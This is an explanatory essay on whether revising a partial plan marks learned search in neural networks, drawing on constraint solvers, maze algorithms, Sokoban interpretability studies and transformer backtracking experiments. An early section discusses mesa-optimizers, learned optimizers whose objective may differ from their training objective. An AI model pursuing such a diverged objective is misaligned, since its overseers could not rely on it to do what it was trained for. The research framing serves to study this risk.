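# Revising a Partial Plan as a Test for Learned Search in Neural Networks

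## Search, propagation and partial plans

Learned search is search that a neural network carries out internally because of its training, not because a programmer wrote it in. Some networks that learn to solve puzzles and mazes hold a plan, a set of moves they will make later, in their activations, the intermediate numbers they compute when run on an input. They fill in this plan bit by bit, and a few of them also drop or reroute parts of it. One could treat such revision as the mark of search, because a network that only adds to its plan may just be passing information along. One could also hold that search needs no revision, or that revision can happen without search. Few authors defend any of these views outright, so a reader has to infer much of the debate from what they write about planning, backtracking and optimization.

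Whether a network has learned to search matters for AI safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. The definition depends on internal structure, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer. It reliably holds water in a bottle, but it runs no algorithm, and the person who designed it did the searching. When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer. Its objective may differ from the one its programmers trained it on. For example, an agent might learn to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it might go to the doors, or it might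 competently go to the red objects.

Behaviour alone cannot show whether a network meets this definition. That depends on what its weights and activations do, so applying the definition requires knowing what search would look like inside the network. Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. In a footnote to the 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues also say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent and unsafe objective, which is what worries them.

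NicholasKees and janus (2022) do not settle what "search" means in *Searching for Search*. They count Monte Carlo tree search and A*, two hand-written planning algorithms, as clear cases, and evolution and gradient descent (the procedure that trains networks) as cases on which people disagree. All of these generate candidates, evaluate them and use the evaluations to narrow the field. But an image classifier also narrows a huge space of possible images down to one label, layer by layer, and that does not seem to be what anyone is worried about. A loose definition to start with is that search means finding a solution by considering alternative candidates and choosing among them, though what else it requires is disputed.

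### Guessing and deducing in constraint solvers

Computer scientists distinguished search from propagation in programs for constraint satisfaction problems long before anyone looked for search in trained networks. In these problems, such as Sudoku, each of several variables has a finite domain of possible values, and constraints limit which values can go together. Solvers usually alternate between propagation, which removes values that cannot appear in any solution, and search, which picks a value that might be right and explores its consequences.

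Schulte and Stuckey, in *Efficient Constraint Propagation Engines*, give a small example that can be worked by hand. Let x₁ be 2, 3 or 4, let x₂ be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and let x₃ be −1, 0, 1 or 2. The constraints are x₃ = x₂, x₁ ≤ x₂ + 1 and x₁ ≠ 3. Since x₃ cannot be 3, neither can x₂, and since x₂ cannot be −1, neither can x₃. Now x₂ is at most 2, so x₁ cannot be 4, and x₁ is at least 2, so x₂ cannot be 0. The constraint x₁ ≠ 3 leaves x₁ = 2. Since x₃ must equal x₂, it cannot be 0 either. Both x₂ and x₃ can still be 1 or 2, and the constraints rule out nothing more, so the solver splits the problem by guessing x₂ = 1. This forces x₃ = 1 and gives a solution. Guessing x₂ = 2 would have given another, so the search never has to undo a guess.

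Schulte and Stuckey define a propagator as a function f on domains that never adds values, so f(D) ⊑ D, where ⊑ means that each variable's values on the left are a subset of its values on the right. They also require that if D₁ ⊑ D₂, then f(D₁) ⊑ f(D₂), so starting with fewer possibilities never leaves more at the end. A general theorem in *The Essence of Constraint Propagation* states that every order of applying such rules reaches the same limit, provided no rule is postponed forever. An engine can therefore schedule its propagators purely for speed. The order of a solver's guesses, however, can change how much work it does and which solution it reaches first.

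Satisfiability solvers, which look for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, record which values they chose and which they deduced. *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers* (Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik, 2008) explains that the solver stores with each deduced value the clause that forced it, and stores no such clause with a value it chose. In one of the paper's examples, the solver has already made two choices when it sets x₁ to false. That forces x₂ and x₃ to be false, which forces x₄ to be true, which forces x₅ and x₆ to be false. But one clause in the formula requires x₅ or x₆ to be true, so the solver has to take back a choice. If it takes back x₁, it removes all five values that followed from it. It also learns a new clause, which rules out making the three choices together. It keeps this clause after it backtracks, though it may later delete some learned clauses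 to save memory.

Propagation after a guess is provisional. *Backtracking Search Algorithms* (van Beek, 2006), a standard survey, states that the constraints a solver posted at a node "must be retracted" when it backtracks over that node. Only propagation done before any guess is permanent.

Norvig (2006), in *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle*, describes a program that combines propagation with search. Propagation follows two rules. When a square has only one possible digit, the program removes that digit from the other squares in its row, column and box. When a digit has only one possible place in a row, column or box, the program puts it there. These rules alone solve the easy grid he tries first, but on a hard one they leave 61 squares open, with about 4.6 × 10³⁸ combinations remaining. The program then searches by guessing. For example, one square can be 6 or 9, and trying 9 soon leads to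 a contradiction, which rules out half the combinations. The program examines 25 possibilities in total and guesses in only 9 of the 61 squares, while propagation fills the rest.

Norvig's program never undoes a change. Before each guess it copies the whole grid of possibilities and works on the copy, and if the guess fails it drops the copy and tries the next digit. Norvig uses the name "backtracking search" only for the alternative, in which the program logs every change and reverses it at a dead end. Both versions would make the same guesses in the same order, but someone trying to recognise search by erasures in memory would see them only in the backtracking version, because Norvig's leaves the failed copy intact.

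Solving time also depends on luck. Norvig took a randomly generated puzzle that had taken his program 188.79 seconds, shuffled the order in which the program tried digits, and ran it 30 times. It finished in under 0.02 seconds in 27 runs and took about 190 seconds in the other three. The puzzle has more than one solution, which probably helped the fast runs. The algorithm was the same every time, but the number of wrong guesses it had to abandon evidently varied.

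### Partial plans and how they change

A network's partial plan is an incomplete sequence or set of future moves that it holds in its activations and uses to choose its actions. Information that is present but unused does not count. Extension adds a step and keeps the earlier ones. Revision removes or replaces any step already in the plan. It is called pruning when it removes steps without itself supplying a replacement, and rerouting when it ends with a different path in place of the old one. Backtracking more narrowly means returning, after a failure, to an earlier choice to try an option not yet tried there.

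People easily confuse pruning with backtracking because both remove something. *Constraint Programming* (Rossi, van Beek and Walsh, 2006) illustrates pruning with two variables, x and y, that can each be 0, 1 or 2 under the constraint x + y = 1. If either variable is 2, no value of the other satisfies the constraint, so the solver prunes 2 from both domains without first trying it and failing.

Backtracking requires a guess, a failure and some memory of what has already failed. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) make that memory explicit in the search state, which consists of the partial assignment, the domains after propagation and the alternatives already tried. They train transformers to choose between branching and backtracking, while ordinary code does the propagation. When propagation has already exposed a contradiction,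 the correct choice depends only on the current state, not on how the search reached it. Recognizing a doomed branch before any contradiction appears requires lookahead, which they treat as a harder problem.

A program can also revise values without returning to an earlier choice. Local search, which Rossi and colleagues survey alongside backtracking, starts from a complete assignment that may violate some constraints and repairs it. In one popular version, the program repeatedly picks a variable involved in a violated constraint and gives it the value that leaves the fewest constraints violated. It needs no list of untried options.

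A monotone process changes its state in only one direction, such as by only adding to a set or only removing from it. A process that only prunes is monotone, so a monotone process doesn't have to be one that only extends a plan. Mathematicians also use "monotonic" for a different property, that a propagator preserves order.

### Three ways through one maze

An example maze has six squares connected in a line, C–A–S–B–D–G, where S is the start and G is the goal. Going left from S leads to a dead end at C, and going right leads to G.

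Depth-first search starts at S, takes the first untried corridor at each square, and steps back when none is left. Suppose it tries A before B. A wave from the goal labels G with 0, its neighbours with 1, their unlabelled neighbours with 2, and so on. A traveller at S then keeps stepping to the neighbour with the lowest label. Dead-end filling closes any square other than S and G that has only one open neighbour, and repeats until no such square remains.

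| Step | Depth-first search: current path | Wave from G: newest label | Dead-end filling: open squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | G = 0 | C, A, S, B, D, G |
| 1 | S–A | D = 1 | A, S, B, D, G |
| 2 | S–A–C | B = 2 | S, B, D, G |
| 3 | S–A | S = 3 | (finished) |
| 4 | S | A = 4 | |
| 5 | S–B | C = 5 | |
| 6 | S–B–D | (finished) | |
| 7 | S–B–D–G | | |

At S, depth-first search guesses that the way out leads through A. C turns out to be a dead end, so the search removes C and then A from the path, returns to S and tries B instead. This is full backtracking. The path grows, shrinks and grows again, so it is not monotone, but the set of visited squares is, because it only grows. If the same algorithm had tried B first, it would have followed S, B, D, G in three extensions without revising the path.

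The wave never guesses a label. LaValle points out in *Wavefront propagation algorithms* that each label is already optimal when the algorithm assigns it, so no later step needs to change it and the set of labelled squares only grows. Something like a choice comes afterwards, when the traveller at S compares B (label 2) with A (label 4) and steps to B. Whether the whole process counts as search depends partly on how much weight we give that comparison.

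Dead-end filling makes no guess either. C has only one open neighbour, A, so the procedure closes C. That leaves A with only one open neighbour, S, so it closes A too. The set of open squares only shrinks. Whether the procedure undoes anything depends on what counts as the plan. If the six squares open at step 0 are a rough draft of the route, closing C and A prunes that draft, but if the plan is only the squares left open at the end, there was no earlier plan to revise.

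The filling rule is a propagator in Schulte and Stuckey's sense. It never reopens a square, and it is monotonic, meaning that a square that survives in one set of open squares also survives in any larger set containing it, because it has at least as many open neighbours there. Like their propagators, it can also stop before a single route remains. If a sixth corridor is added from S straight to D, filling still removes C and A but then stops with two routes open, S–D–G and S–B–D–G. Another method is needed to choose between them. The wave still finds the shorter route, because it now labels S with 2 and the traveller steps directly to D.

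### How a network could hold such a process

In principle, a network can run any of these procedures. A few activations can represent each square, such as one for "open" or one for its label, and each round of computation can update a square from its neighbours. Networks differ in how many rounds they can run. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which caps the serial steps behind a single prediction, as NicholasKees and janus stress. Each layer also has its own weights, so training has to produce a routine separately in every layer that needs it. A recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly. Each pass is called a tick, and some networks run several ticks before each action.

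If each layer or tick performs one step, then in the small maze dead-end filling needs two layers or ticks, the wave needs three to reach S, and depth-first search needs seven, including its wrong turn. Depth-first search also has to store which corridors it has tried. A network could avoid backtracking by following A and B at the same time in different activations, and then no step of the plan would have to disappear.

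A language model can write out its steps and backtrack in the text, as the transformers of Phua and colleagues do. When a plan exists only in the activations, researchers have to look for it in other ways. Sometimes they follow the network's output round by round. The post *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* does this for a recurrent maze-solving network and infers dead-end filling from the plots, which is suggestive, but it doesn't test the mechanism. Other researchers have used more elaborate methods to study networks that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, find paths in graphs or solve Sudoku.

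The most common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict one piece of information from the activations, such as whether the route will pass through A. A probe can succeed by detecting something that correlates with its target. NicholasKees and janus give the example of probes that seem to detect king safety in AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, but might be detecting the number of pieces on the board. Even a feature that is present in the activations may play no part in choosing the move.

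Researchers therefore use interventions, in which they change activations or weights and observe the effect on the output. Ablation, the bluntest kind, disables a component, often by setting its activations to zero or to their average, to measure what the network can no longer do. Interventions have a drawback too, since features are so intertwined that editing one tends to disturb others. NicholasKees and janus warn that a linear probe that finds no candidate plans shows only that there are none in a form such a probe can read. The network may also be searching over something other than routes, such as the obstacles that every route must deal with.

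Suppose a network solves the small maze and a researcher uses a probe to read, at each tick, whether A is on the route. Under depth-first search the reading goes off, on, off, and under dead-end filling it starts on and goes off. A leaves the plan in both cases, so this probe alone can't show whether the network took back a guess or reached a consequence that needed two ticks to arrive. A probe for B is more useful, because B comes on only after A has gone under depth-first search but is on throughout under dead-end filling. The researcher could also intervene on the network. Depth-first search needs a record that A has failed, so if that record were wiped while the search stood at S, the path should run into A a second time. A network that fills dead ends has no such record to wipe. The hard part is finding where the record would be.

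## The case that revising a plan is the mark of search

The idea that revision is the mark of search combines two claims. The necessity claim is that any system that searches must at some point revise a partial plan. The sufficiency claim is that any system that revises a partial plan is searching. A person can accept one without the other. On its own, the necessity claim only lets us rule out search in a network that never revises, while the sufficiency claim only lets us infer search in a network that does.

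### Why a searcher would have to revise

A process that builds a plan one step at a time and never removes a step can succeed only if every step is right when it is added, because a wrong step stays in the final plan and makes it fail. When the known facts force a step, the process is only propagating and makes no choice. Otherwise it has to guess, and it can't recover from a bad guess.

Suppose a puzzle has ten points where a process must pick one of two options, and only one option at each point leads to a solution. A process that picks at random and never goes back solves the puzzle once in 1,024 attempts on average. If each pick is right 90% of the time, it solves about 35% of such puzzles, and at 99% it solves about 90%. So a network that solves most of its puzzles may just be guessing well, and the claim that revision is necessary is strongest when the puzzle gives few hints about which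 option is right.

In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argue that search is useful in varied, branching environments like chess and Go, because it finds the best action for the case at hand, whereas the heuristics built in by training have to work for every case. A commenter on the post doubted this, suggesting that a large enough bundle of learned heuristics could play chess well. Another replied by describing a game with almost no hints for heuristics to use. A player starts with a random string and on each of ten turns adds either A or B to the end, after which the hash function SHA-256 scrambles the whole string. The player wins if the first bit of the final string is 1. The first commenter conceded that heuristics seem unable to replace a tree search here, but said they had meant the claim for "realistic" tasks, a term they couldn't yet define.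 Later in the thread they became unsure whether a neural network could learn the game to some extent.

A player who picks letters without trying them out wins this game about half the time. A player who tries up to five sequences in their head, dropping each one that loses, wins about 97% of the time. Only the second player revises, as the necessity claim predicts.

The second player could also have worked out all five sequences side by side and picked a winner, without ever dropping a plan to try another. This is the main reply to the necessity claim, but working this way takes more memory. Van Beek points out that backtracking search works on one solution at a time and so needs only polynomial space, meaning that its memory use grows modestly with the size of the problem. In the hash game, each extra turn doubles the memory needed to hold every sequence at once. The necessity claim is therefore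 most plausible for a system too small to hold its options side by side.

The claim also has to be about many problems rather than one run. Depth-first search of the six-square maze revises its path or not depending on which corridor it tries first, and it would be odd to say that the same algorithm searches in one case but not the other.

### Why revising would show search

The claim that revising a plan is sufficient for search depends on what a network must do to drop a step because it led to failure. The network must first include the step provisionally, before establishing whether it will work. It must then compute something about where the step leads and use the result to decide whether to keep it. This process has a candidate, a test and a choice, which are most of what the loose definition of search requires.

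Propagation alone doesn't withdraw a value it has deduced, at least when its rules are exact and the problem stays the same. A constraint solver that also guesses withdraws a deduced value only when it withdraws the guess that led to it. So if a network settles on a step and later drops it while the puzzle is unchanged, the natural explanation is that the step was a guess or followed from one.

The inference from revision to search works only if the plan consists of commitments. Activations that a researcher reads as "the route goes through A" may instead mean "nothing has excluded A so far", like an open square when a maze is solved by dead-end filling. In that case, they can switch off without any guess having failed. A programmer knows which of the two a variable in an ordinary program stands for, but a researcher studying a trained network has to find out.

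### Who relies on the idea, and how far

Standard teaching about search includes backtracking. *Control and Implementation of State Space Search*, a set of university lecture slides, lists "Backtracking from failures" next to the systematic search of alternative paths. An older source, Newell and Simon's Turing Award lecture *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, describes search more broadly as generating symbol structures and progressively modifying them until one is a solution. Adding to a structure also modifies it, so a process could fit this description without undoing anything.

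Forum discussions of learned optimization often use trial and error as a clear example of search. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* describes watching a child play logic puzzles. When she starts a new game, she uses a lot of random trial and error with backtracking, which the commenter compares to Monte Carlo tree search. As her intuition builds up, she recognises solutions earlier, sometimes as soon as she sees the puzzle, until the game gets harder and the trial and error returns. To the commenter, this looks like search. That gives some support to the sufficiency claim, but the comment leaves open whether she is still searching when she solves a puzzle on sight. The necessity claim implies that she is not.

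Researchers who look inside networks use revision as evidence more directly. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) study a recurrent network that learned to play Sokoban by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They accept "avoiding or improving bad plans" as evidence of evaluation, and much of their evidence consists of cases where the network drops a route that can't work and forms another.

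That falls short of the full criterion. An agent could avoid a bad plan by never forming it, which would leave no revision to observe. Bush and colleagues also use the word "search" when the network only extends a plan. They call it forward search when the network lengthens a route square by square from a box towards a target, and backward search when it works back from a target. So they do not seem to hold that search requires revision. They also don't rest their case on revision alone, since they separately test whether the plans affect what the agent does.

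Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyze another Sokoban network of the same design in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They describe how it removes the last few steps of a blocked route so that an alternative can emerge, and call this "a form of backtracking". This is the closest any of these authors come to treating revision as a sign of search. But they do not include revision among the four things they say a search algorithm needs, which are a way to represent states, a model of which states each action leads to, a heuristic for deciding which states to explore next, and a value function for choosing the final plan. They argue that the network is a mesa-optimizer because of its planning process and learned value function. Backtracking is part of that planning process, but they do not claim that a network must backtrack to be a mesa-optimizer.

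Other definitions don't require revision. *Risks from Learned Optimization* gives the example of a network that predicts the outcomes of potential plans and searches among them. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, a forum post, uses "search" for a process that evaluates several candidates before returning the best one. A network could do either without adopting a candidate as its plan and then dropping it. None of these definitions requires both halves of the criterion, and most require neither.

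### The criterion in its most defensible form

The strict version, on which any change to a plan shows search, is too easy to refute. What follows is a reconstruction of the best version, pieced together from the arguments above, and no author named here states it. A network is searching if it revises a partial plan and meets three conditions:

1. Guidance: the dropped steps were really guiding its behaviour, so it would have followed them if it had acted at that moment.
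2. Failure: it dropped them because it detected that they led to failure, while the puzzle itself stayed the same.
3. Live alternative: it replaced them with an option that was still open and that it had not already rejected.

The claim that revision is necessary also needs a restriction. A network must at some point revise in this way to solve its puzzles reliably if it faces unforced choices and lacks the room to hold all the options at once.

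The guidance condition has to be about what the network would have done, because the network never carries out a step that it drops before acting. One way to check the condition is to make the network act early. In levels that Bush and colleagues built, their agent carries out a bad first step when it has to move at once, but drops the same step when it gets extra time. The condition fails when a researcher is reading something that the network doesn't use. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited activations along the directions that a probe had learned for the agent's own movements, they produced the intended action in only 20.7% of cases, compared with 53.2% when they edited channels that they had identified by hand. Both figures are low partly because these activations matter only when the agent is not pushing a box. They argue that the rest of the gap arises because probes also put weight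 on channels that merely correlate with the plan. A step could therefore disappear from a probe's reading while the plan that drives the agent stays the same.

The failure condition excludes the most common reason a plan changes, which is that the agent has moved. Suppose a network in the six-square maze plans to go from S through B and D to G, and the traveller walks to B. The network then removes the step from S to B, which is revision by definition, but only because the traveller has already taken that step. Bush and colleagues train their probes to predict labels that change in the same way, because the labels describe only what the agent will do on a square in the future. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, input showing the agent or a box in its new position cancels the activation for the move just made. Anyone who counted removed steps in a Sokoban game would find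 many even if the first plan had been perfect.

Revisions are harder to interpret when the puzzle itself changes. Bush and colleagues added a wall partway through some levels to block the agent's planned route, and the agent formed a new one. They take this as evidence that it evaluates its plans. But the old route failed because the experimenters changed the level, not because the agent had guessed wrong. A network that recomputed its whole route at every step, without guessing, would respond in the same way. They also removed walls to open up a better route. The agent switched to it in some levels and kept the old one in others. The old route still worked, so even the switches were not responses to a failure. This is why the condition requires the puzzle to stay the same.

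A network can also delete a route because another route beat it. Taufeeque and colleagues started their network with two partial routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. Both reached the target, but the network kept the longer route, whose activation was stronger on arrival, and deleted the shorter one, which was also valid. A defender of the criterion could widen "failure" to include losing to a better candidate, since many search algorithms drop candidates for that reason. That wouldn't obviously cover this case, because the deleted route was the better one by length. It would if "better" meant having the stronger activation, but then any deletion by a stronger rival would count as a failure and the condition would exclude very little.

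The live-alternative condition fails when a plan fades. On a 40 × 40 version of one level, the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied could not extend its plan beyond 10 to 15 squares, because the activations decayed with distance. Bush and colleagues showed their agent levels in which the agent itself was absent. It still planned routes from boxes to targets, but in some of these levels it later lost the plan and represented none, which they could not explain. No other route replaced the lost one in either case.

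The replacement step must also be one the network hasn't already rejected. A network that drops A at the dead end in the small maze but keeps no record of the failure may add A again. It has then detected a real failure and dropped a step that was guiding it, but it has put the same step back.

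## The case that search does not need backtracking

Several well-known algorithms explore many alternatives without ever returning to an earlier choice. Breadth-first search extends every partial solution by one step and repeats this until one of them solves the problem. It never picks one option over another, so it has no choice to undo.

In the number game CountDown, the player has to reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing a few given numbers, using each exactly once. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the numbers 96, 11, 78 and 22 and the target 16. Its depth-first program starts with 96 − 78 = 18 and 22 − 11 = 11. It then tries 18 − 11 = 7 and 18 + 11 = 29. Neither is 16, so it goes back, undoes 22 − 11 and tries 18 − 11 with the original 11 instead.

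Breadth-first search would list all 24 possible first operations, since there are six pairs of numbers and four ways to combine each pair. Each leaves three numbers and 12 possible second operations, which makes 288 ways to get down to two numbers. Each of those allows four last operations, for a total of 1,152. One of the 288 uses 96 − 78 = 18 and 22 ÷ 11 = 2, and then 18 − 2 gives the answer, 16. The algorithm reaches this answer without undoing a step.

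Textbooks count breadth-first search as search. *Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) cites Russell and Norvig's textbook when it lists breadth-first and depth-first search as "blind" search, which explores without hints about where the goal is. In the paper's experiments, a searcher repeatedly chooses from a frontier, the set of states it has discovered but not yet visited. Breadth-first search always takes the oldest state in the frontier and depth-first search takes the newest, so going back is just what happens when the newest state lies on another branch. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer doesn't require revision either.

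### Beam search and the leading candidate

Beam search is a variant of breadth-first search that needs less computation. At each step it keeps only the highest-scoring partial solutions, up to a fixed number called the beam width, and permanently discards the rest. Qin and colleagues tried it on CountDown, among other search strategies, and found that narrow beams gave shorter searches but missed more solutions.

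The example above shows how a narrow beam can miss a solution. Suppose the algorithm scores a set of remaining numbers by how far its sum is from 16, and allows only results that are positive whole numbers. With a width of one, it keeps 96 − 78 = 18 after the first step. After the second step it keeps 22 − 18 = 4, because the remaining 11 and 4 add up to 15, which is 1 away from the target. But 11 and 4 can only make 15, 7 or 44, and the algorithm can't return to a set it dropped. With a width of three, it also keeps 18 and 2, whose sum is 4 away from the target, and the last step gives 18 − 2 = 16.

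Beam search refutes the claim that search needs backtracking, but not clearly the broader claim that it needs revision, because a defender of the necessity claim could count discarding candidates as a kind of revision. If a network running the width-three beam had to act after two steps, it would presumably follow its top candidate, which subtracts 18 from 22. One step later, that candidate has failed and another has replaced it. This meets all three conditions of the reconstructed criterion (guidance, failure and a live alternative), although the algorithm never went back to anything. Breadth-first search refutes both claims, because it doesn't rank its candidates and so none of them guides anything before the end.

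Dynamic programming solves each smaller version of a problem once, stores the answer and uses the stored answers to solve larger versions. The wave in the six-square maze works like this. People don't usually call dynamic programming a search method, so it is a weaker counterexample, but it also compares alternatives without backtracking.

### When propagation leaves nothing to undo

A solver can also avoid backtracking by doing more propagation first. Freuder (1982), in *A Sufficient Condition for Backtrack-Free Search*, relates the structure of a constraint problem to search in which the solver never has to undo a guess. The result concerns problems whose constraints each link two variables.

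A solver that assigns variables in a given order will never reach a dead end if the problem is strongly k-consistent and k is greater than the width of the order. The width, which is unrelated to beam width, is the largest number of earlier variables that share a constraint with any single variable. The value of k measures how much propagation has already happened. A problem is k-consistent if, whenever k − 1 variables have values that fit together, any further variable has a value that fits with them. It is strongly k-consistent if this also holds for every number smaller than k.

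For the proof, let the width be w. When the solver reaches a new variable, at most w earlier variables constrain it, and their values already fit together. Strong consistency at level w + 1 guarantees that the new variable has a value compatible with all of theirs. The remaining earlier variables share no constraint with the new one, so they can't cause a conflict.

For example, let x, y and z each be 1, 2, 3 or 4, with x < y and y < z. A solver that starts by guessing x = 4 has no value left for y. Propagation over pairs of variables leaves 1 or 2 for x, 2 or 3 for y, and 3 or 4 for z. If the solver then assigns x, y and z in that order, each variable has at most one earlier neighbour, so the width is 1 and consistency at level 2 is enough to avoid backtracking. The solver still has to choose among four solutions, but any value that fits the previous one will work. If it assigns x, then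 z, then y, the width is 2 because y has two earlier neighbours, and the solver can pick x = 2 and z = 3, which leaves no value for y.

Freuder applied the result to constraints that form a tree, as they do here. A tree always has an order of width 1, so propagation over pairs is enough to avoid backtracking. It may not be enough if the constraints contain loops. Suppose three variables must all differ and each can only be 1 or 2. Any value of one variable is compatible with some value of each other variable, so propagation over pairs removes nothing, yet the problem has no solution.

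More propagation therefore means fewer wrong guesses, but it takes more computation. In Sudoku, each square shares a constraint with 20 others. The last square a solver fills has 20 earlier neighbours, so an empty grid has width 20 and the theorem's condition is strong consistency at level 21. Even checking every set of four squares means going through about 10.9 billion combinations of digits. Given digits make the problem easier, and the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but this explains why Norvig's program does some fast propagation and guesses the rest.

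A solver that propagates constraints until no choice can fail is weaker evidence against the necessity claim than breadth-first search. It makes choices and never revises them, but after propagation it doesn't need to consider where a choice leads, so a defender can reasonably answer that no search is left. The result matters more for interpreting trained networks, because two networks could solve the same puzzles, one by guessing and revising and the other by propagating until no guess can go wrong. A network that never revises may therefore still be solving a hard puzzle, with training having moved the work into propagation.

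### The price in memory

The best argument that search needs backtracking is still the memory required to hold every option at once. This memory doubles with each turn of the hash game and grows faster in some other puzzles. If a puzzle offers three options at each of ten steps, breadth-first search may have to hold 3¹⁰ = 59,049 partial solutions by the end. Depth-first search, which backtracks, holds its current path and the untried options along it, about 30 items. An eleventh step raises these figures to 177,147 and about 33.

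The number of options also grows quickly in real puzzles. A CountDown game can be played in 1,152 ways with four starting numbers and 46,080 ways with five. The hard Sudoku grids that Qin and colleagues used leave 50 to 60 squares to fill. If 50 of them could each hold one of two digits, there would be about 10¹⁵ combinations. A trained network has a fixed number of activations, so it can't hold a frontier that keeps growing. At some size it has to keep some options and drop others, and if it drops the right one, it can only recover by going back.

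Backtracking takes time, though. A tree with three options at each of ten steps has 88,572 states below the root, and depth-first search may have to visit nearly all of them one after another. A network that has only a few dozen layers or ticks before it must answer can't do that. So a shortage of memory favors revision only if the network has enough sequential steps. A transformer that makes a single prediction has many activations in each layer but few layers, which suits a wide, shallow search better than a narrow, deep one. If a puzzle is both too wide and too deep, the network has to rely on learned guesses about which options are promising, and will sometimes fail.

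The number of options is also often much smaller than it looks, because different sequences of moves lead to the same state. In the CountDown example, 96 − 22 = 74 followed by 78 − 74 = 4 leaves 11 and 4, the same two numbers as 96 − 78 = 18 followed by 22 − 18 = 4. The width-three beam uses two of its three places on these duplicates. Merging them would free one place for a different state.

On an open grid, ten moves in four directions make 1,048,576 sequences, but they end on at most 121 different squares. The wave therefore needs only one label per square, and a network with a few activations per square could run it without committing to a route. Some transformers that find paths in graphs also seem to combine routes that meet.

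Merging is safe only if the state includes everything about the past that affects the rest of the plan. If a maze has a locked door, reaching a square with the key is a different state from reaching it without the key, so the number of states doubles. In Sokoban the state has to include the position of every box. Four boxes on an open 8 × 8 board can stand in 635,376 arrangements, and including the agent's position makes about 38 million states. A network could avoid this by planning a route for each box separately, with only 64 squares to consider per box. But boxes get in each other's way, and when two routes conflict, the network has to change one of them or fail. Merging therefore removes the reason to revise a plan in a simple maze, but not in a puzzle whose parts interact.

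### Language models that write their search out

When a language model writes out its search, researchers can compare backtracking with trying several answers in parallel. Qin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on CountDown with four numbers and on hard Sudoku. Some models learned from full records of a depth-first search, including its wrong turns. Others learned from the same records with the wrong turns removed, leaving only the correct solution path.

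At test time the backtracking model wrote one long search of up to 4,096 tokens (the word pieces or symbols that a model reads and writes). The direct model wrote many separate short answers, with some randomness so that they would differ. A problem counted as solved if any of them was right. This scoring is fair for these games because answers are easy to check, but it would not be fair for problems whose answers are hard to check.

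To compare the two fairly, they counted arithmetic operations instead of tokens. Each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so the computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length. One text of 4,096 tokens needs about 8.4 million of these token-to-token comparisons, while eight texts of 512 tokens, with the same total length, need about 1.05 million. The rest of the computation per token is the same in both cases.

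With equal computation, the direct model beat the backtracking model on CountDown at every budget tested, but the backtracking model won on Sudoku. The researchers suspected that search depth explained the difference, since a CountDown game takes three operations and a Sudoku grid takes 50 or more entries. When they made CountDown deeper by chaining two games together, the direct model's lead shrank and in some cases reversed. They also made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more squares, which shrank the backtracking model's lead for the models with 38 million parameters, but the results for the 17-million models were unclear. Each test used 200 problems, so small gaps are unreliable.

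Depth would matter because each additional choice lowers the chance of getting them all right. With 90% accuracy per choice, a handful of attempts is nearly always enough to solve a puzzle with three choices, but 64 attempts solve a puzzle with 50 choices only about 28% of the time. A model that backtracks keeps the part that was right instead of starting over with each attempt.

The CountDown results may also understate the value of backtracking, because the search that the model learned to copy was not very good. The depth-first program solved only 57% of the games, and the backtracking model made much the same mistakes. Training a version on records that skipped one step of the search helped it match the direct model. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, also helped. The backtracking model then solved nearly 70% of the test games at the largest budget,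 more than the program it had learned from. The same kind of training made the direct model much better at solving games on the first try, but its attempts became so alike that making more of them no longer helped much.

These results count against the claim that search needs backtracking. The direct model never revises within an answer, and a set of its answers often includes a solution that the backtracking model misses. But part of this search happens outside the network, because an external check chooses among the model's candidates. When the direct model writes only one answer, it may just be guessing well.

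### Learning when to go back

Other researchers have studied whether transformers can learn to backtrack at all. Phua and colleagues found that their transformers learned to list the nodes of a tree reliably in breadth-first order but failed at depth-first order. In breadth-first order, the next node follows from a queue written in the text, whereas depth-first order requires the model to collect the branches it has finished from many places in the text. The transformers succeeded at depth-first order when each step listed those branches.

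The researchers found a further problem on logical formulas with 50 variables. The decision to go back should depend only on the current state, but an ordinary transformer also used the history. Given the same state after two different histories, it chose the same action only 71% of the time. It solved 16.5% of the formulas when it saw its whole history and 4.8% when it saw only the current state. The researchers then trained a model on the same records but blocked each decision from reading earlier decisions. This model solved 93.4% from the current state alone. So a transformer can learn this decision, but ordinary training on records of search doesn't reliably teach it.

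Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a simplified transformer can learn to backtrack while searching a hidden tree. The agent sees only its current node, whether that node is a dead end or the goal, and its own history. The network has two attention heads, which look up earlier information. One tracks the branches already tried at the current node, and the other detects failure and sends the agent back up. They prove that training on trees one and two levels deep, with a reward only for reaching the goal, produces this mechanism, and that it then works on deeper trees. But backtracking is unavoidable in this setting, because the agent can only move to a child or back to the parent. In the setting of Kim and colleagues, the searcher can jump to any state in the frontier, so it does not need to climb back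 up.

Existing language models do not necessarily choose well from a frontier when they have one. Kim and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, on binary trees with six levels. It did about as well as picking frontier states at random, and a version that wrote out its reasoning did worse. Training on examples of search improved the model's performance.

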